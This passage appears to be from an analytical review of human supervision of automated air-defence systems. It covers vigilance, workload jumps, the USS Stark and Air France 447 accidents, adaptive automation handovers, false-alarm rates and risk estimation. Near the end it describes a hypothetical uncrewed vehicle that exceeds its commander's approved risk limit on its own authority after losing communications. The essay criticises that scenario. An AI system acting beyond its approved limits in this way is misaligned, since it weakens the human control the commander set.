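The evidence on skill supports part of Bainbridge's argument. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with progressively less automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were rusty but mostly intact, though many seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who reported letting their minds wander while the automation flew tended to do worse at these tasks.

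The manual skill that Bainbridge expected to fade lasted fairly well in these pilots, who had flown by hand a lot earlier in their careers. This does not settle her warning about the next generation, since people who never had the skill cannot retain it. The pilots' weakness in mental tasks is the more worrying result for air defence, where the crew's part in an engagement is almost entirely mental.

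### Does the jump in workload do harm?

A workload transition is a sudden change from low to high demand on an operator, or the reverse. The best-known review is *Workload Transition* (1993), which Beverly Huey and Christopher Wickens edited for a panel of the US National Research Council. The panel focused on teams such as tank crews, who may wait for many hours and then have to fight within moments, and compared them with groups such as ambulance and cockpit crews.

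The panel found little research on the transition from calm to action, so it reasoned mostly from related fields. Stress narrows attention and makes it harder to keep several things in mind, but it does less damage to responses that people have practised until they are automatic. Lack of sleep makes long waits harder, and someone who has just woken may think poorly for several minutes. Crews that use quiet periods to plan and talk through possible events are better prepared when one occurs. The panel therefore emphasised training, rest and preparation during the calm.

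Later experiments on the jump in workload itself have had mixed results. Devlin, Moacdieh and colleagues, in *Transitions Between Low and High Levels of Mental Workload*, list studies in which performance after a transition was worse than under a constant load, better, or no different. There are two main explanations. One is that a demanding spell uses up mental resources, which take time to recover. The other is that a change prompts people to reassess how much effort the task needs, which can help if they judge it correctly and are not overloaded.

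Devlin and colleagues asked 21 students to watch up to 16 simulated drone video feeds for targets while they rerouted aircraft, dealt with fuel leaks and answered messages. Each student completed four 15-minute scenarios, in which the workload stayed low, stayed high, rose gradually or rose suddenly. Students responded faster and more accurately in the scenarios where the workload rose than in either constant-workload scenario. Whether the rise was gradual or sudden made little difference.

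This is good evidence that a jump in demand does not necessarily hurt performance. But even when the load was low, a side task came up about every 20 seconds, so nobody had time to get bored. The whole scenario was also shorter than the wait before most real emergencies.

In *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, Thornburg, Peterse and Liu ran a study that was closer to a real watch. They had 36 people with no nuclear experience monitor a simulated reactor in a four-hour session. A single alarm came after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours, and the participant had to clear it by following a written procedure. Half the participants could use phones, books and the internet while they waited.

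| Alarm came after | Cleared it | Time left in the session |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 11 of 12 | 150 minutes |
| 2.5 hours | 7 of 12 | 90 minutes |
| 3.5 hours | 4 of 12 | 30 minutes |

Much of the steep decline may be due to later groups having less time, as the right-hand column shows. Those who succeeded took 51 minutes on average, although the procedure was meant to take about 20, so the last group had little chance of succeeding. Thornburg and colleagues acknowledge this bias for the last group. The middle group had an hour less than the first, which weakens that comparison too.

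The distraction result does not have this flaw, because both conditions had the same mix of alarm times. Of the 18 people in each condition, 14 cleared the alarm without distractions and 8 cleared it with them. This does not fit well with the idea that a little distraction helps. The mismatch may come from the tasks, since an operator can search for targets in short bursts but has to work through a long emergency procedure in order.

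How much attention people had paid before the alarm did not predict how well they handled it, but with 36 novices and a confusing set of procedures, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The modelling in *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading* suggests that attention does matter. When compared with data from a nuclear accident-response experiment, the model predicted worse performance after low attention. When compared with data on defensive target tracking, it predicted a larger effect when the task was difficult.

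Together, the experiments suggest that a sudden rise in work is not harmful in itself, but that hours of near-idleness beforehand may be. The evidence for the second claim is much weaker, and nobody seems to have tested it on a trained crew with less than a minute to respond.

### USS Stark and Air France 447

The frigate USS Stark was on patrol in the Persian Gulf on the evening of 17 May 1987. Iraq and Iran were at war, and Iraqi aircraft often flew down the Gulf to attack tankers. None had attacked an American warship. The Navy's investigation gives approximately this sequence:

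- **8.00 pm.** An American radar aircraft reports an Iraqi jet, and the Stark begins to receive its position.
- **9.05 pm.** The jet turns towards the ship. The watch team does not notice the turn.
- **9.07 pm.** The jet fires an Exocet missile from about 22 nautical miles, and soon afterwards a second one.
- **9.08 pm.** The Stark radios the jet for the first time and asks it to identify itself.
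- **9.09 pm.** The first missile hits, and the second follows within half a minute.

Thirty-seven sailors died, and the ship fired nothing. Its Phalanx gun was on standby, and the crew armed the decoy launchers only seconds before the impact. Nobody was at one of the weapons consoles, and the crew had switched off the audible alarm on the radar-warning receiver because it sounded so often. A lookout saw the missile before anyone in the combat centre knew about it.

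An Exocet covers 22 nautical miles in a little over two minutes, so even after the launch the crew had more time than in the 58-second example. They had also known about the aircraft for an hour before that. A lapse in vigilance contributed, since nobody noticed the turn, but the larger failure was that the crew didn't expect an attack. So many earlier encounters had been uneventful that they treated a possible attack as routine traffic. The officer in charge of the watch at first put off a radio call because he thought the jet would turn away, as others had done.

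Putting the Phalanx in automatic mode might have helped, but according to accounts of the attack, the ship's superstructure blocked the gun's view in the direction of the missiles, so the crew would also have had to turn the ship. Leaving such a gun on automatic for a whole patrol also endangers every friendly aircraft that comes near. The crew needed to raise its readiness once an armed aircraft approached, and it had time to do so.

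On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, more than three and a half hours after leaving Rio de Janeiro. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against stalling. The captain had just gone to rest, and one of the two copilots took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

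The correct response was to hold a normal pitch and thrust and wait. The airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, yet neither pilot mentioned it. The French investigators, the BEA, found that the autopilot disconnection had completely surprised the crew and that the copilots had no training in hand-flying at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

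These pilots were awake and paying attention to the flight. They had been discussing the weather and had just changed course to avoid some of it. Their case fits Bainbridge's argument about practice much better than Mackworth's about watching. The automation had flown nearly every minute of high-altitude cruise in their careers, and it returned control to them when the instruments were wrong and the controls behaved unfamiliarly.

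That outcome was not typical. The BEA also studied 13 earlier incidents in which airliners temporarily lost their airspeed readings, and those crews kept control. A poorly prepared reserve makes disaster more likely, but not certain.

The two accidents call for different remedies. The Stark's crew had plenty of warning but did not act on it. The pilots of flight 447 acted within seconds but lacked practice.

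### What keeps people ready

**Rotation** has the oldest evidence. When Mackworth alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, performance stayed close to its initial level. Thornburg and colleagues also suggest shorter shifts or more breaks, but did not test either. However, a rested person has to learn the situation when they arrive. If that takes 15 minutes and the watch lasts 30, the operator fully understands the situation for only half the watch. Arriving 15 minutes early solves this, but covering a day then takes 36 hours of staff time instead of 24. Rotation is therefore most useful for simple watching, such as a lookout's job, and least useful for an officer who has to understand the whole battle.

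**Prompts** during a quiet watch require fewer resources. In Mackworth's tests, a telephone message asking the person to do better restored performance for a while, and telling people after each signal whether they had caught it largely prevented the decline. Simple reminders have done less well. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues played chimes to nine students during one of two four-hour drone sessions, to draw their attention back at intervals. The chimes produced no measurable benefit, and some participants couldn't see why the system was prompting them when they were already working. This group was distracted only 12 per cent of the time, so there was little to improve. The one person who was often distracted did seem to follow the chimes, but a single case is weak evidence that they work.

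Designers can also insert artificial targets, as airports do when they project images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. In 2007 Wolfe's team found that short bursts of searching with frequent targets and feedback reduced the errors that people make because targets are rare. On a live warship, a fake missile on the screen could prompt a real launch, so artificial targets would have to appear on a separate display or while the weapons are locked. Bainbridge opposed the related idea of making the computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it.

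**Periodic manual work** addresses both awareness and skill. Cummings and colleagues mention switching the automation off for a period once an hour. A 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy provides some direct evidence for this. Participants monitored an automated system that sometimes failed, and those who did the task manually for ten minutes in the middle of the session caught more failures afterwards than those who monitored throughout. A ship's crew could likewise identify airliners itself on quiet nights, as the Dutch design allows. But this would maintain only the skills that quiet nights require, and identifying airliners is not much like sorting missiles from friendly jets during a raid. Every handover also has its own risks, which the next section examines.

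**Drills** are the only way to practise an attack. Bainbridge thought that well-learned responses could "buy time" in failures that are not quite instantaneous, provided that people rehearse them often on a realistic simulator. A 1992 meta-analysis by James Driskell and colleagues found that the benefit of practising beyond the point of first success halved after about 19 days and disappeared within five or six weeks, which is shorter than many naval deployments. After flight 447 and similar accidents, regulators addressed a known gap by requiring airlines to train pilots in recovering from full stalls. But no trainer can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge also wanted operators to practise general strategies for working out what is wrong. Patriot crews had trouble with this in the unscripted tests that Hawley described.

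Graded readiness states don't require anyone to stay fully alert for weeks. A warship can cruise with part of its crew on watch, staff more of its weapons in a dangerous area, and call everyone to battle stations when an attack seems likely. Each step moves the workload transition earlier, while there is still time to wake people, explain the situation and check the equipment. Controlled experiments seem to be lacking, and the case for graded readiness rests on practice and on accidents such as the Stark's.

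The burden on the crew depends on how often the trigger occurs. Suppose a ship goes to a higher state of readiness for 30 minutes whenever an armed aircraft comes within 70 miles. With four such aircraft a day, the crew is at higher readiness for two hours, which it can probably sustain. With 20, it is at higher readiness for up to ten hours, and the higher state becomes another routine that people stop taking seriously. The crew of the Stark had seen so many Iraqi aircraft that it had come to treat them as routine, even without raising its readiness.

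A fixed trigger would have helped there, because it does not depend on an officer who has come to expect that nothing will happen. The ship's orders could have required the crew to staff every weapons console and turn the ship to give the gun a clear view whenever an armed aircraft came within a set distance, however harmless it seemed. That works only if the crew has several minutes' notice. When the radar first detects an attack as a missile 25 seconds away, as in the fast case described earlier, there is no time for either step, and the crew has to rely on whatever they set up before the calm began.

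## Can control be shifted in time without new errors?

A crew that cannot stay sharp for weeks might still cope if the machine took on more work only when an attack began. But the change takes attention, because someone has to notice it and work out who is now doing what, just when time is shortest. Well-timed help clearly improved performance in some experiments, but in others people missed the change or lost track of what the machine was doing.

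### Does well-timed help work?

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, gave 16 young adults a simulated reconnaissance mission with one aerial and one ground vehicle. In each five-minute mission, participants identified targets that the aircraft found, steered the ground vehicle round obstacles, answered radio messages, and pressed a key whenever an icon on the map moved. They worked under three arrangements:

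- **Manual.** The participant did everything.
- **Static.** Halfway through the mission, software took over identifying targets.
- **Adaptive.** The software took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon moves.

The first two rows below cover the second half of the mission, and the workload ratings cover all of it.

| | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
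|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, as participants rated it (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Adaptive and static help were both much better than none. With adaptive help, participants noticed about a third more icon moves than with static help (the paper gives the gain as 54 per cent in one place and 34 per cent in another) and reported less workload. The difference between adaptive and static help in answers to questions could be due to chance.

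The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues is good evidence that taking work off a busy person helps, but weak evidence that a trigger does better than a timer. They credit the advantage of adaptive over static help to a trigger that responds to each person's needs. This is hard to believe, because in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, participants got the same help at the same moment as in the static missions. The adaptive software came on for every participant in the harder missions, and in the easier ones it stayed off for only three participants in the first round and one in the second. The software never handed the task back, so the experiment did not test the return to manual work.

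The 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, described earlier, tested a change in the opposite direction. Returning to manual work for ten minutes helped people catch later failures. They monitored an automated engine display while tracking a target and managing fuel. One group took over the engine task on a fixed schedule. In another group, only people who had been missing too many failures took over. Both groups benefited, which matters for a ship because a fixed schedule needs no sensors and surprises nobody. A little confusion over the handover would also do no harm on a quiet night.

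In a 2004 study by David Kaber and Mica Endsley, participants controlled a simulated process and monitored a second display. Automation at a low, intermediate or high level ran the main task for 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time, and participants did it by hand for the rest. The level of automation had the most effect on the main task, where low-level automation gave the best performance and intermediate levels gave the best awareness. The share of time under automation had the most effect on workload and on the second display, which participants monitored better when the automation ran for longer. Combining the best level with the best time share did not give the best result, so a designer cannot choose the two separately and expect the benefits to add up.

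Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell tested timing more directly in 2007 by comparing well-timed help with the same help at random moments. Operators supervised simulated attack drones, and the system slowed the vehicles when a neural network detected from physiological signals that the operators were overloaded. Operators did better with this help than with none or with help at random moments. The study was small, but unlike the 2009 experiment, it supports the claim that timing matters.

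The form of the help limits how far this result applies to air defence. Slowing the drones gave operators more time without taking any task away from them, so there was no handover to misunderstand. A ship cannot slow an incoming missile, so its automation can relieve the crew only by taking over some of their tasks, and the crew must then keep track of which ones.

### The half-minute after a change

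*Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023), a Naval Postgraduate School dissertation, reports three studies with 40 participants each, mostly mid-career military officers, who did four cockpit-like tasks at once. In the third study, one task, keeping a moving marker on target, switched between manual and automatic every five minutes during a 20-minute session.

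Pupils widen with mental effort. Participants' pupils were larger in the 30 seconds after a switch than in the 30 seconds before it, and their own workload ratings also differed before and after the switch. Rowan found no difference in pupil size between the full minute before and the full minute after. So a switch meant to relieve people can briefly add to their workload.

The extra effort around a switch may matter less than it seems. Performance did not measurably drop around the switches, although the software recorded scores only as five-second averages and might have missed a short lapse. Each session also moved between light and heavy task load, which may have caused some of the extra effort. People can also make decisions while working harder. But 30 seconds is more than half of the 58 seconds that the slow missile in the earlier example leaves for a decision, so a switch at the start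 would affect most of that time.

A more serious problem was that people did not know which mode they were in. Six people misread the mode in the second study, so Rowan added training on the switches. Even so, fifteen participants in the third study did not immediately notice that automatic tracking had begun, despite six separate cues. Misreading the mode did little harm in this task, but with weapons it can kill, as when the Patriot director in 2003 ordered his launchers to ready without realising that one would fire.

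A more conspicuous announcement might help, but it could make people miss something else. In a preliminary experiment with a different group of 16 people, Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants noticed 35 per cent of icon moves while they were working on the aircraft's targets, but only 13 per cent of those that coincided with a flashing request from the ground vehicle. The request also gave them something to do, so the flash may not fully explain the difference. But a large flashing notice that the machine has taken over could easily make an air-defence crew miss an aircraft turning towards them. A spoken announcement would leave their eyes free, but they could miss it if someone was already talking.

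### Asking first or simply taking over

Crews might follow a change better if they made it themselves. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested this with 24 Army aviators at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The aviators averaged almost 2,600 flight hours and completed four ten-minute sessions with tasks much like Rowan's.

Software estimated the aviators' workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, the software proposed to take over a task, and when it fell below a lower threshold, the software proposed to give one back. In "voluntary" sessions, a switch changed colour and the aviator decided whether to accept. In "forced" sessions, the software reassigned the task and the aviator could not reverse this. Half of the sessions also had a panel that showed the workload estimate and the two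 thresholds.

The simulation froze from time to time, and the aviators answered questions about it. Perception questions were about the current state of the display, such as which lights were on, while comprehension questions were about the wider situation.

| | Comprehension (0–1) | Perception (0–1) | Radio task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary, no panel** | 0.85 | 0.51 | 62 |
| **Voluntary, with panel** | 0.82 | 0.60 | 77 |
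| **Forced, no panel** | 0.70 | 0.62 | 48 |
| **Forced, with panel** | 0.57 | 0.66 | 41 |

Voluntary changes preserved comprehension and were associated with much better results on the radio task. Part of the gain in comprehension may simply be memory, because one question was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people who had worked the switches themselves had an obvious advantage. Even so, Rowan's participants lacked exactly this knowledge. Perception was slightly worse with voluntary changes, perhaps because deciding took some of the aviators' attention.

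Vogl and colleagues also concluded that the panel raised workload, which would weaken the case for Inagaki's proposal to show operators what the automation is doing and why. They based this on a statistical combination of ten measures, but the aviators' own workload ratings hardly differed with and without the panel. Only two of the ten measures clearly differed individually, multitasking efficiency and responses to warning lights, and the published averages for both were better with the panel. The published average for the aviators' ability to predict what would happen next was also better with the panel, although the paper's summary says the opposite. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the finding is a better reason to test explanatory displays under load than to remove them.

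The resulting recommendation is to make changes voluntary by default and to reserve forced changes for emergencies such as an imminent collision. On a warship, however, the surge is itself the emergency, and an officer with 58 seconds and an unidentified aircraft on the screen might never see a switch change colour. The result is more useful for the minutes beforehand, while a group of aircraft is still approaching. The machine can then propose to take over handling the airliners, and the crew has time to answer and to remember what it agreed to. During the surge, the machine would make changes without asking only if the crew had accepted them before the watch, as in the Dutch working agreements.

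### Fifty false changes for five real ones

All of this assumes that the trigger is responding to a real surge. On a long watch, most activations will be false alarms, even if the trigger is accurate. Suppose surges occur in 5 of 1,000 hours on watch, and the trigger raises the level of automation in 95 per cent of the surge hours but also, by mistake, in 5 per cent of the quiet ones.

| | 5 surge hours | 995 quiet hours |
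|---|---|---|
| **Level rises** | 4.75 | 49.75 |
| **Level stays the same** | 0.25 | 945.25 |

The automation level rises correctly about 5 times and wrongly about 50 times, so only one change in 11 or 12 is justified. This happens even with a decent trigger, because surges are so rare that a small error rate in the quiet hours produces far more changes than the surges do. For half of the changes to be justified, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

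The trigger can improve on either fixed level, even though it is usually wrong when it acts. A ship that always runs at the high level spends all 995 quiet hours there, and the trigger cuts this to about 50. A ship that always runs at the low level meets all five surges without the extra help, but with the trigger it would meet only one surge in 20 that way.

The harm done by unnecessary changes to a higher level of automation depends on what that level allows. If the machine merely starts to identify airliners, 50 unnecessary changes are a nuisance. If the gun may fire without permission, they are dangerous, and probably more so than allowing this during 50 quiet hours picked at random. A trigger that responds to hostile-looking tracks will raise the level by mistake when friendly traffic resembles a threat, and the weapon may well make the same mistake.

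Requiring a second test before the level rises would remove most false changes. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, the ship would have

5 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 4.5 true changes and 995 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 2.5 false ones.

However, it would miss a surge about once in 2,000 hours instead of once in 4,000, and the second test takes time. Independence is also hard to achieve, because two tests that both rely on the ship's radar will tend to fail together.

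False changes also affect how the crew treats the real ones. In experiments published in 2000, Neville Moray, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Makoto Itoh had people manage faults in a simulated heating plant, where some faults needed a quick response and the automation could have authority to act. Participants' trust in the automation depended strongly on how reliable it was. On a ship, that reaction could make the trigger less effective. The crew would see about ten false changes for each real one and might reasonably learn to ignore them all, much as the Stark's crew had switched off an alarm that sounded too often.

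The same three researchers had earlier proposed a level between 6 and 7 for emergencies, in which the machine announces its next action and then takes it without waiting for a veto. They wanted to avoid surprising the operator when there was no time to object. The announcement would help most if it were rare and nearly always followed by a real event. A designer could make it more so by letting the sensitive trigger change only routine work and having the machine announce aloud only the few changes that affect weapons.

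### Separate thresholds for on and off

In the earlier raid example, the machine took over the friendly and neutral tracks when the total number of tracks reached 30 and returned them when it fell to 20, to avoid short cycling. The table compares this pair of thresholds with a single threshold of 30.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
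| **Tracks** | 27 | 31 | 29 | 32 | 28 | 31 | 26 | 24 | 21 | 19 |
| **One threshold** | off | on | off | on | off | on | off | off | off | off |
| **Two thresholds** | off | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | off |

Work passes between the crew and the automation six times in ten minutes with one threshold, but only twice with two. If each change requires half a minute of extra effort from the crew, as Rowan's results suggest, then with one threshold they spend three minutes adjusting to automation meant to reduce their workload.

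The gap delays the return of work to the crew. They get it back for good in minute 7 with the single threshold and in minute 10 with the pair. The delay equals the size of the gap divided by how fast the count falls, so if the count fell by two tracks a minute, a gap of ten would take five minutes to cross. If the count settled at 25 after the raid, the machine would keep the work indefinitely, and the crew would lose the practice that quiet hours are supposed to give them.

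A designer could create the same gap by raising the "on" threshold instead, but that delays help when the crew needs it. If a raid adds five tracks a minute, moving the threshold from 30 to 35 adds a one-minute delay, longer than the 58 seconds in the missile example. For routine work, it is therefore better to switch automation on early and off late. For permission to fire, however, switching off late could endanger friendly aircraft returning just as the attack ends. A time limit like the one in the earlier operating envelope would end that permission regardless of the track count.

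A system can also keep its help on for a fixed time. Rusnock (2013), in *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling and Evaluation of Adaptive Automation*, simulated an operator who watches for changes and threats reported by several unmanned vehicles. The system helped for a set time, from 1 to 30 seconds, before checking whether to withdraw. Longer help reduced the operator's workload and awareness, and most of the effect came within the first 10 seconds. She concluded that fixed durations were better for lowering workload, while "off" thresholds were better for keeping awareness.

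These results come from simulated operators. One of the two measures of awareness was the time spent watching the map, excluding any time with the help on, so awareness by that measure falls almost by definition when the machine takes over. Rusnock's tests of different thresholds for turning the help on may be more useful to designers. The thresholds ranged from 10 to 40 on the model's workload scale, and nearly all of the change came between 24 and 25, so a team that tested only 10 and 20 would have concluded that the threshold hardly mattered. In the busiest scenario, average workload was about 16 to 17 with any threshold up to 24 and about 19 with any threshold of 25 or more, compared with 20.6 without help.

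### A change every five minutes or every 18 hours

The earlier objection that laboratory participants are mostly students applies to some of this work, but Rowan tested mostly serving officers and Vogl and colleagues tested experienced aviators. The Dutch trial that favoured adaptive automation also used naval personnel.

The length of the sessions is a bigger problem. The missions in the 2009 experiment lasted five minutes, Vogl and colleagues' sessions ten, and Rowan's twenty. His participants met a switch every five minutes. In the trigger example, the level rises about once every 18 hours on watch, and for a real surge about once every 200 hours. Someone who has just practised a switch, and expects another within minutes, will probably notice it sooner than someone who last saw one two days ago. The experiments may therefore understate how often a crew would miss a change, and how long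 it would take to recover after hours with little to do. (The research on sudden jumps in workload has the same gap.)

Some differences favor navy crews over the study participants. A navy can drill its crews on one system for months, give a change of weapons mode an unmistakable alarm, and have a colleague confirm the change aloud. The participants had an hour or two of training, no such alarm, and no colleague to confirm the change. A crew with all three advantages might notice nearly every change.

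The favourable results also concern routine work, such as identifying targets in a reconnaissance mission or watching an engine display. They support moving this kind of work to the machine while a surge is still building. None of the experiments tested changing who decides to fire once a missile is on its way, so the results provide much less support for that.

A closer test would put trained crews through a series of four-hour watches, most with no attack and several with a false trigger. Researchers would measure how long it takes after each shift of control until every crew member can say correctly which tasks the machine now handles, and whether that time increases between the first watch and the tenth.

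## Can situational risk be measured well enough to set the level?

Changes in the level of automation need to come at the right moment, even if the crew always knows which tasks the machine is handling. A rule that ties the level to danger works only if a person or instrument can tell how dangerous the situation is. Time is fairly easy to measure, but the probability that an approaching aircraft is hostile is much harder to estimate, and the choice between machine and human can depend on it.

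### The break-even share of hostile contacts

In the earlier comparison of a machine with a hurried human, half of all contacts were hostile. The machine missed 2 per cent of hostile contacts and fired on 5 per cent of harmless ones, while the human missed 30 per cent and fired on 2 per cent. The table uses the same invented rates and counts each error as 1. Only the share of contacts that are hostile changes.

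| Hostile share | Machine's cost per contact | Hurried human's cost per contact |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.035 | 0.160 |
| 10% | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| 0.02% | 0.050 | 0.020 |

For each hostile contact, the machine avoids 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28 misses. For each harmless one, it adds 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 wrong shots. If *p* is the hostile share, the two do equally well when

*p* × 0.28 × cost of a miss = (1 − *p*) × 0.03 × cost of a false fire.

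If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the machine is better than the human only when the share is above *p* = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.28), or about 9.7 per cent.

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false fire, the break-even share drops to 0.03 / (0.03 + 2.8), or about 1.1 per cent. If a false fire is ten times as bad as a miss, it rises to about 52 per cent. To apply the rule, a navy therefore needs an estimate of *p* and a judgment about how the two harms compare, and no sensor can supply that judgment.

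The lowest row of the table is close to a real case. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft sorties to enemy missiles around the Patriot batteries in 2003 at about 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, the machine in this example would be the better choice only if a miss were more than about 430 times as bad as a false fire. A miss could conceivably be that much worse, because the coalition feared chemical warheads and a fighter carries only one or two people, but that judgment is very different from treating the two errors as equal.

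It is also unclear what to count. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, so the board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If every unit had seen every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and one classification error per million would have produced two or three false targets. The hostile share can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per observation, per aircraft or per alarm, and the error rates have to use the same unit as *p*.

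The error rates may also change with *p*. People miss more targets when targets are rare, as the luggage experiments showed, so a designer can infer little about a person's miss rate on a quiet night from their 30 per cent miss rate during a raid.

### Estimating risk while a system is running

Engineers who build automated cars and robots already try to measure risk from moment to moment. A common measure is time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds. A designer can program the car to warn the driver at four seconds and brake at two, using only quantities that radar measures directly.

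Time to collision doesn't account for how people react to one another. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down before a child appears. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) argues that physics-based measures are therefore not enough for human-like judgment of risk. (Cyber-physical systems are those in which software controls physical equipment, such as a car.) The paper describes an approach using a Bayesian network, which links possible causes and effects by probabilities and updates them as evidence arrives. The network can include the road layout, the weather, the lighting and how other road users are likely to respond. The software has to choose which features to observe, project them forward, and rate the danger of the situation it predicts.

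Schneider and colleagues also want the system to assess its own condition. A car copes less well with the same traffic when its camera is fogged. Such an assessment could have helped the cruiser Gettysburg in 2024, when the crew on watch did not know that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft was faulty.

If a system can estimate risk during operation, its designers don't always have to assume the worst case, which makes a machine slow down or stop in many situations where it could safely continue. But when perception relies on AI, its uncertainty is often so high that protective action would start too often. Combining several successive readings reduces this problem but requires a short wait. Schneider and colleagues say that identifying the relevant risk factors and combining them into a boundary between safe and unsafe is still an unsolved problem. They would keep simpler, conventionally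 engineered protection underneath as a last defence.

Using estimated risk to set the level of automation is still uncommon. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), an essay on software that changes its own behaviour, finds that such systems rarely consider estimated risk when they make decisions. Proposals often leave the hard step of setting thresholds to others. *Self-Healing by design* (2026), on systems that recover from cyberattacks, proposes making autonomy proportional to the owner's appetite for risk, and possibly to the system's current health, but leaves that step to developers.

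*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) illustrates what might happen at such a threshold with a scenario in which a commander sets a risk limit for an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle needs a 7 per cent detour to stay hidden, which is more than the commander approved, so it slows down and asks for guidance. It then takes the detour on its own authority because it has entered an area with poor communications, and the commander approves afterwards. The lost radio link therefore leads to less human control when the estimated risk justifies more. The scenario ends well, but it is hypothetical and provides no test evidence.

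### Why intent is harder to measure

A crew can use time to arrival to judge how long they have to respond, but not whether an object will attack them. A friendly jet at the same distance and speed as the slow missile in the earlier example would take just as long to arrive.

Situational risk is easier to measure in driving than in air defence. Other drivers nearly always want to avoid a crash, and engineers can record millions of ordinary journeys to learn how drivers behave. Air-defence designers have few real attacks to learn from, and an enemy who understands how the system estimates risk can fly in a way that keeps the estimate low.

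Designers can at least search beforehand for conditions in which the machine goes wrong. Litton, Drusinsky and Michael (2024), in *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems*, propose a method for this:

1. Software generates many simulated situations at random.
2. It scores them by how useful they are for finding the border between correct and incorrect behaviour.
3. It keeps the best of them, generates new situations that resemble these, and repeats the process.
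4. A learning program then uses the results to recognise correct and incorrect behaviour, both in tests and during operation.

This search finds rare failures that random testing would probably miss. Litton and colleagues applied it to self-driving car software in simulation, as a proof of concept. A similar search might show at what speed and angle of descent a friendly aircraft starts to look like a missile. A crew could not use it to predict how often friendly aircraft will fly that way tomorrow, and it can find only failures that the simulator can reproduce.

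### A formula for automation risk

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a more general way to calculate what automation does to risk:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A. E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm if it occurs. These terms correspond to *q*, 1 − *r* and *C* in the earlier inequality about human checks, so the formula separates how often the machine errs from how often people catch the error.

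A runs from 0 to 1 and is the highest of three ratings:

- **Decision authority** is 0 if a human decides, 0.5 if a human approves, and 1 if the system decides.
- **Override** is higher the harder it is for people to step in.
- **Detection** is higher the longer people take to notice a failure.

Srivastava and Sah use the highest rating, not the average, because one weak point may be enough to let a failure through. At level 6, a weapon system decides unless someone objects, so the first rating is presumably 1. The combined score, A, is then also 1 whether the crew has half a minute or half a second to veto a shot, so it doesn't reflect the difference that matters most to them.

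The numerical example is a lender that handles 1,000 loan applications a month. The system fails in 3 per cent of cases, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With high automation, 85 per cent of failures get through, for an expected loss of $1.275 million a month. With human review, 15 per cent get through, for an expected loss of $225,000. Review saves $1.05 million and costs $100,000, so it is worth having. But the 85 and 15 per cent figures are assumptions, and they determine the result.

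The full model adds the costs of automation and oversight, and the best value of A is the one with the lowest total. That value falls as failures become more likely or more severe, which is the stakes rule in mathematical form. The time rule has no obvious place in the model, because the formula counts harm only when someone or something carries out a faulty output. It leaves out the harm done when a missile hits the ship because a human approved the defensive shot too late. A navy could add that harm to the cost of oversight, which would bring the model close to the cost comparison used above.

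The main case study is Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 after it installed faulty software. Srivastava and Sah estimate that the firm could have lost at most about $500 million and that 90 per cent of failures would lead to harm. They divide the actual loss by these figures and conclude that the probability of failure was about 0.98. This does not follow, because an expected loss is an average over many deployments and $440 million was the loss from one. A firm that suffered such a failure only once in 1,000 deployments would still lose the same amount when it happened. Srivastava and Sah also rate Knight's automation at about 0.9, although fully autonomous trading should score 1 under their own definition.

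Nobody has validated the formula on real data, and Srivastava and Sah leave that to future work. They want more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with low automation, and experts to rate each system's automation level. They also need to know how many similar systems ran without an incident. Air defence has only a few public accidents and, as an earlier section described, almost no record of errors that crews caught. Because the approach is Bayesian, an organisation can start from typical rates in its field and revise them as incidents accumulate, but with so few incidents the estimate would mostly reflect those starting rates.

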